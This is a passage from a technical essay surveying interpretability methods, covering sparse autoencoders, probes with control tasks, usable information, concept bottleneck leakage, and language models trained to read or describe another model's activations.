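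How much this matters depends on the use. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the features as "highly monosemantic", and a latent that misses some instances of its concept may still fit that description when it does fire. But someone using a latent to detect deception also needs it to fire every time the model is deceptive. *Position* recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, and a partial detector can be good enough for that. If a latent points researchers to a concept they hadn't thought to look for, they can collect examples and test for it by other means.

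### A different charge for activity

Among possible remedies, Chanin and colleagues list hierarchical sparse coding, an older method that arranges latents in a tree. It can leave the decoder linear and change only the charge. In the simplest case, with one parent and one child, the charge is

$$\Omega=\sqrt{f_p^2+f_c^2}+f_c .$$

The first term covers the parent and its child together, and the second covers the child alone. For "short", the penalty is now $\sqrt2+1\approx2.41$ with separate latents and $\sqrt2+\sqrt2\approx2.83$ with the combined latent. For other S-words, it is 1 with either code. The new penalty therefore favours the readable code, reversing the earlier preference.

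The designer has to arrange the latents in a tree before knowing what they will mean. "Short" belongs under "starts with S", "adjectives" and "words about length", but a simple tree allows each latent only one parent. Still, the calculation shows that the bottleneck causes the problem, since the same linear decoder can be used with either code.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

If readable latents reveal what a language model has learned, a model that has learned nothing should not produce them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia models, a series of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared autoencoders trained on the activations of several versions of each model:

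- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same randomised model, but with the learned vectors for individual tokens left in place
- a control, in which each occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so that the input had no consistent meaning

The autoencoders used the TopK rule with 32 active latents and had 64 latents for each dimension of the activations. The researchers sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had a language model describe them. They then gave the same model passages with some tokens marked, and it had to classify, from the description, whether the marks showed where the latent was active.

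In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Reconstruction measures also differed much less between the trained and randomised models than between either and the control. In small models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. This result fits an earlier test by Bricken and colleagues, who shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and found many latents for single tokens, such as "file", but could not make much sense of the rest.

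The latents from trained and random models did differ in how abstract they were. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight has three bits. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In random models it stayed low, so most latents responded to one token or a few.

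A latent for the word "file" gets a high score because it is easy to explain and easy to predict. It is meaningful to a person, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned. The explanation scores therefore measure readability, but they don't show whether the latents describe the model's own computation. Heap and colleagues say that trained models may well contain features that random ones lack, and that the average scores fail to show the difference. Their result doesn't affect the evidence from interventions, since a random model has no sensible predictions for an intervention to change.

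One possible explanation is that language is already sparse before it enters the network. Suppose the input to a layer is $x=Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of features and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A layer with random weights $W$ outputs

$$Wx=(WD)z .$$

A linear layer changes the features' directions but not the features themselves, so a sparse linear code can still find them. Real layers are not linear, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random nonlinear networks may preserve this sparse structure or even make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more.

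The result may be specific to text. Heap and colleagues point to earlier work on chess, in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. A word like "serendipitous" is rare and has a definite meaning, so a search for sparse units in text will tend to find meaningful ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. If that is right, sparse units are readable partly because of the link between rarity and meaning in text.

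*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises the autoencoder instead of the language model. It compares ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose decoder directions stay at, or close to, their random starting values. These random baselines score nearly as well as the ordinary autoencoders on the usual tests, so a good score is weak evidence that training has found the right directions.

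### Latents that change with the random seed

Bricken and colleagues hoped that latents might correspond to real features of the model, and were somewhat encouraged when they compared two transformers trained from different random starts. They matched each latent from one transformer with the most similar latent from the other. The median correlation between the activations of matched latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

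Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran a stricter test. They changed only the autoencoder's random starting weights, keeping the language model, the data and its order fixed. A matching algorithm paired each latent in one autoencoder with exactly one in the other, first by encoder weights and separately by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

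Two autoencoders with about 33,000 latents each, trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, autoencoders with 131,000 latents shared 30%. Training more autoencoders only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

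Shared latents had better explanations on average, but some latents without a partner also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. Its nearest available partner in the other autoencoder responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder might have concluded that the model has no feature for these country names.

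The overlap fell as the number of latents grew and rose with longer training. It was also greater for autoencoders trained with a penalty on activations than for those using the TopK rule, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders with such a penalty had reported more than 90% agreement. The overlap therefore depends heavily on the sparsity rule and the number of latents, even though all of these decoders are linear. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local minima of the loss where training can end.

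They conclude that the latents are one useful way to divide up the activations, not a universal list of features. Feature splitting supports this view. When Bricken and colleagues increased the number of latents from 512 to 4,096, one latent for base64, a format that encodes data as text, became three. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The original latent and the three that replaced it are all meaningful, so someone still has to decide how finely to divide the format.

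### Features with more than one dimension

The linear representation hypothesis has historically combined two claims, that each feature lies along a single line and that activations are sparse sums of features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) disputes the first claim and presents a systematic search for features that need several dimensions. If it is right, the decoder can still sum features, but a single latent with a fixed direction can't fully represent a multidimensional one.

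Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius one. An autoencoder could describe the circle with four latents, pointing east, north, west and south. A day at 51° would need two active latents, with strengths of 0.62 and 0.78, which add up to a sparsity penalty of 1.40. With seven latents, one pointing to each day, every day needs only one active latent and has a penalty of 1, so the penalty favours using seven latents.

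Those latents would be very easy to label and would get a perfect score on an explanation test. But a list of seven separate latents doesn't show that Sunday is next to Monday. A reader would have to compare the latents' directions to discover the circle, so the code can be readable one latent at a time and still misrepresent how the model organises the days.

A continuous quantity, such as the time of day, has no natural number of latents, because each additional latent reduces the sparsity penalty or the reconstruction error a little more. Bricken and colleagues wondered whether this could explain why features keep splitting as autoencoders grow. It might also explain some of the disagreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose suggest that different random starts could break up the same nonlinear feature in different ways, and there is no reason for two autoencoders to place their latents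 at the same points on a continuous circle.

### What a nonlinear decoder would change

The definition of a sparse autoencoder does not require a linear decoder. *Position* begins with an encoder and a decoder that can be any neural networks, and adds a sparsity penalty to the code. But an unrestricted decoder would allow the numbering trick described earlier, so a designer who wants to represent circles needs to relax the linear restriction without removing all limits on the decoder.

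One option is to put the latents in groups of two or three, give each group its own directions, and penalize the number of active groups. The days of the week could then share one group. The decoder is still linear, but for a group of two the reader has to interpret a position in a plane instead of a single strength. The axes within the plane remain arbitrary, because rotating them changes neither the reconstruction nor a penalty that depends only on the length of the group's vector.

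A second option is to let each latent pass through its own nonlinear function before the decoder adds the results:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_i g_i(f_i).$$

This is the additive form that Lachapelle and colleagues studied for images. A single latent could now represent the whole circle, with $g(f)=(\cos f,\sin f)$ in the relevant plane. To rule out the numbering trick, the functions would have to be smooth and limited in how sharply they can bend, since a curve that winds through the whole space could again reach any activation vector from one number. The sparsity penalty would also need to count active latents instead of adding up their strengths, because a sum would arbitrarily penalize a day at a large angle more than one at a small angle.

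A nonlinear decoder would make interventions harder to interpret. With a linear decoder, raising a latent by one adds the same vector $d_i$ to the activations in every context. With the additive form, the change depends on the latent's current value, but not on any other latent. With a general nonlinear decoder, the change could depend on every latent, so a description such as "this latent adds Arabic script" might be accurate for some sentences but not others.

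Neither option would prevent absorption. A group or a curve for "short" could include "starts with S" just as a single direction can, and the sparsity penalty would still be lower for one active unit than for two.

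## What simple probes and label predictors can show

Behjati's probe for character slots had two layers, so it could have done part of the unit extraction itself. Researchers who study language models have argued about this problem since at least 2019. A weak decoder is supposed to improve the representation during training, but a probe reads a frozen representation, so weakening the probe only changes how to interpret a good score.

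### Random labels as a control

A powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves the whole sentence. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's score could come from the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, an early language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence. They trained probes to predict from these vectors which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word has.

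For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo's training could not have arranged its vectors by these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

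| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the random one. Shrinking the hidden layer reliably raised selectivity, but dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, did not.

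The nonlinear probe often mislabelled "Systems" in company names as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probe found separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" and used its extra capacity to combine them.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes it easier to identify the word, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech.

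The results were harder to interpret when the probes had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% accuracy with a selectivity of −0.7, while a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, reached 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6. ELMo may contain grammatical information that the bilinear probe can't extract, or the stronger probe may itself have learned more of the task, and selectivity alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

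A control is useful only if it matches the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning succeed when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main experiments scored higher than the control with shuffled labels. The mean difference, called selectivity, was 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

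### The case for the best probe available

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation $R$ and a property $T$, such as the part of speech. This is the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. A probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

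$$I(T;R)\ \ge\ H(T)-H_q(T\mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty without the representation and $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the probe's cross-entropy. The better the probe predicts, the closer the bound comes to the true value, so one should use the best probe available, however complex it is.

On this view, a probe can't add information about the property $T$, because no computation on the representation $R$ can increase the information $R$ contains about $T$. It is therefore a false choice to ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task.

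Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control tasks. Giving each word one fixed tag removes the ambiguity of words like "love", which can be a noun or a verb. The ideal probe for such a task is a lookup table, so selectivity penalises memorisation, even though knowing a language involves memorising a great deal.

But they acknowledge that, under their definition, we would learn only about the language from a perfect probe, not about BERT. This is because BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different vectors, so its vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentences.

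Pimentel and colleagues' experiments also depend on what a probe can learn in practice. They used deep probes in eleven languages to compare a multilingual BERT with vectors that ignore context. The estimated information about parts of speech was higher for BERT in only five. BERT's vectors also identify the word, so in theory they can't contain less information than the context-free vectors, but the estimate for Turkish was 0.13 bits lower. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training probes on limited data, and conclude that researchers should define "ease of extraction" more rigorously.

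### Information for a given class of decoders

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide such a definition. They begin with a family $\mathcal V$ of functions that an observer is able to use for prediction. The observer's uncertainty about $Y$ after seeing $X$ is the lowest average loss that any function in the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log f[x](y)\big].$$

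Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that $f$ gives to the correct answer $y$ after receiving $x$. The usable information is the improvement over predicting without $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

The table gives the usable information, in bits, about the first bit, $a$, for the three codes from the two-bit example. It shows how much the answer depends on the family.

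| The observer can use | Code $(a,\ b)$ | Code $(a\text{ XOR }b,\ b)$ | Code $(a+b,\ a-b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any function of one number in the code | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A linear classifier on both numbers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A network with one hidden layer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three codes contain the whole bit, as the last row shows. A linear classifier recovers all of it from the sum and difference, but an observer limited to one number recovers only half. A high score from a linear probe therefore doesn't mean that a person could label the individual numbers.

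If the family $\mathcal V$ contains every function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information, which is what Pimentel and colleagues want to estimate. A linear probe measures the information available to linear functions. The two camps are therefore largely measuring different quantities, and a result means little unless the researcher names the family.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the plain text but is almost useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Decrypting it creates usable information. Similarly, an encoder that untangles its input can make more of the information in it usable by a weak decoder.

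Keeping the family simple also has a practical benefit. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information from a limited sample, and the bound gets looser as the family grows more complex.

Researchers still use the framework. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses it to compare representations, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version for single examples. The value for a single example can be negative, which means the observer would have predicted better by ignoring the input.

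The theory doesn't specify which family of functions to choose. Linear functions are reasonable if the question is what a network's next layer can easily use. Nobody has written down which functions a person can apply to a vector.

### Concepts with names

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoid some of this difficulty because their designers choose in advance what the code should mean. People label each training example with concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and a final label, such as its species. One network predicts the concepts from the input, and a label predictor, often a simple one, predicts the final label from the concepts alone. A user should then be able to see which concepts led to a decision and correct any that are wrong.

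The concept network usually outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each concept, and the score can carry more than the concept. Suppose two species of bird both have red wings half the time and plain wings otherwise, so wing colour says nothing about the species. The concept network gives these scores:

| Bird | "Red wings" | "Plain wings" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species A, red | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
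| Species A, plain | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Species B, red | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Species B, plain | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Every score is correct when rounded to 0 or 1, but the rounded scores are not enough to identify the species. A label predictor that adds the two unrounded scores and checks whether the total exceeds 1 is nevertheless right every time. This predictor is linear, so keeping it simple did not stop it from using the information that rounding removes here.

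Correcting a score can also make the prediction wrong. If a user sees a red bird of species B and raises its "red wings" score from 0.8 to 1, they are only confirming what the model had already detected, but the sum becomes 1.1 and the prediction changes to species A.

Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as the information that the scores $\hat c$ add about the label $y$ once the hard, yes-or-no concepts $c$ are known:

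$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid\hat c,c).$$

In the bird example, this is one bit, the whole of the label.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a demonstration by Mahinpei and colleagues on handwritten digits. The label is whether the digit is odd or even, and only two concepts are active. If these identify one odd and one even digit, and all ten digits are equally common, perfect yes-or-no concepts allow an accuracy of only 60%, because they determine the label for two digits and leave the other eight to guesswork. If the concepts are given as scores instead, models can reach high accuracy even when the concepts are uninformative. The paper explains that the scores are a projection of the image onto a few directions, which keeps some of the image's structure whatever the directions are called.

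The most direct remedy is to round the scores before the label predictor receives them. In the bird example, this reduces accuracy to chance, which is the correct result for those concepts. Rounding doesn't remove every leak, though. If the concept network wrongly labels plain wings as red more often in one species, those errors still carry information about the species.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an improvised information bottleneck. The more principled aim is for each concept's representation to keep all the information about that concept and nothing else. Training a model to predict the concept achieves only the first part of this aim, because nothing in the training removes other information. Concept embedding models try to reduce the conflict between accuracy and interpretability, but the paper criticises them because their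 richer representations tend to leak more.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) takes a more favourable view of leakage. It distinguishes leakage about other concepts from leakage about the label, and covers label predictors with a side channel that bypasses the concepts. A designer might reasonably accept some leakage if the list of concepts is incomplete. For example, if two bird species differ only in their beaks and no concept mentions beaks, a model without leakage can't tell them apart. But if a model uses leaked information to do so, its concept scores don't fully explain its decisions.

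### Language models that read activations

Other researchers have gone to the opposite extreme and used a whole language model as the decoder. LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a language model to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The answers are easy to read, but the decoder is powerful and has extensive knowledge of its own.

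Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such readers on a wider range of tasks. The oracle starts as a copy of the model it has to interpret. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and at each placeholder the researchers add an activation vector $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$, scaled to the same length:

$$h'=h+\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

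The training data, about a million examples, included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the answers came from the activations by fine-tuning the target model on information that the oracle did not have. In one test, each of 20 target models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word wasn't in the prompt, and the oracle had never received activations from a fine-tuned model. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. This is good evidence that some of the information came from the activations, although the oracle was usually wrong.

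In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that a common test of readers trained by the LatentQA method did not require activations. The test asks for facts such as a country's currency. They compared the reader with the same language model given the original text and the question, but no activations. With one model, both averaged 64%. With another, the text-only version did better, at 68% against 61%.

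They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and answered the questions from the reconstruction, again averaging 64%. A reader could therefore pass the test by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge, a shortcut that later papers call text inversion.

For a stricter test, Li and colleagues invented people and trained the target model on their biographies. The prompt gave only a name. When the facts fitted the name's likely origin, the LatentQA reader identified the person's country 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and to zero when they used wholly invented names and facts. On the shuffled version, the reader's answers matched stereotypes about the names better than they matched what the target had learned.

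They also did the reverse, teaching the invented facts to the reader and not to the target. The reader still gave the "correct" favourite food 45% of the time, although the target's activations could not have contained it. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, because the reader's training dataset had at most ten possible values for each fact. Even so, the result shows that a fluent, correct answer may contain no information about the model under study.

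Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the shuffled test. Accuracy for their open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training data, and reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. More varied training seems to help a reader use the activations, but most answers were still wrong.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make text inversion less useful during training. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This change alone raised the score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.435.

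The improved oracles still often invent details. Sampling several answers helps identify the unreliable ones. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but these were only 19.4% of all cases. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found that agreement across twenty samples was the best-calibrated measure of confidence for free-text answers. However, agreement doesn't show where an answer came from, because an oracle that answers from what it learned in training rather than from the activations could repeat the same mistake every time.

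A failure to answer is equally hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that a concept may be present in the activations even if the oracle can't put it into words. Linear probes remain a strong alternative for a question fixed in advance. Bauer and colleagues trained their oracles further on a set of narrow tasks and consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. But a probe needs labelled examples for each question, while an oracle can be asked any question.

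### An autoencoder whose code is text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) returned to reconstruction in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their encoder is a language model that describes an activation in words, and their decoder rebuilds the activation from that description. Anyone can read the description, but that may not guarantee an interpretable representation.

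Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four released models of this kind. A separate language model that saw only the description chose the correct continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. But when it compared the descriptions with the text, it found no support for between 76% and 93% of their claims. (A claim without support in the text might still describe something the model had inferred.)

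Lek and colleagues also retrained the method on three models to see how the descriptions changed. To test whether a description was specific to its own activation, they replaced it with the description of a closely related text, such as one where Bob lends Alice a book instead of Alice lending one to Bob. At the start of training, the matching description made the correct answer roughly two to three times as probable as the substitute did. Within a few hundred updates, the ratio had risen to between three and eleven. The descriptions therefore carried more specific information as reconstruction improved, but the share of unsupported claims also rose.

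Both can happen because the training reward depends only on how well the decoder rebuilds the activation. In one example, the text gave a singer's real surname as Grizzell, and the description included several wrong names, such as "Ellzell". A wrong name with a similar spelling may help the decoder almost as much as the right one.

Lek and colleagues propose an alternative, Flow-NLA, which trains the decoder to use the description to remove noise from activations. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth in unsupported claims, but they acknowledge it may still reward false statements that help predict the activation.
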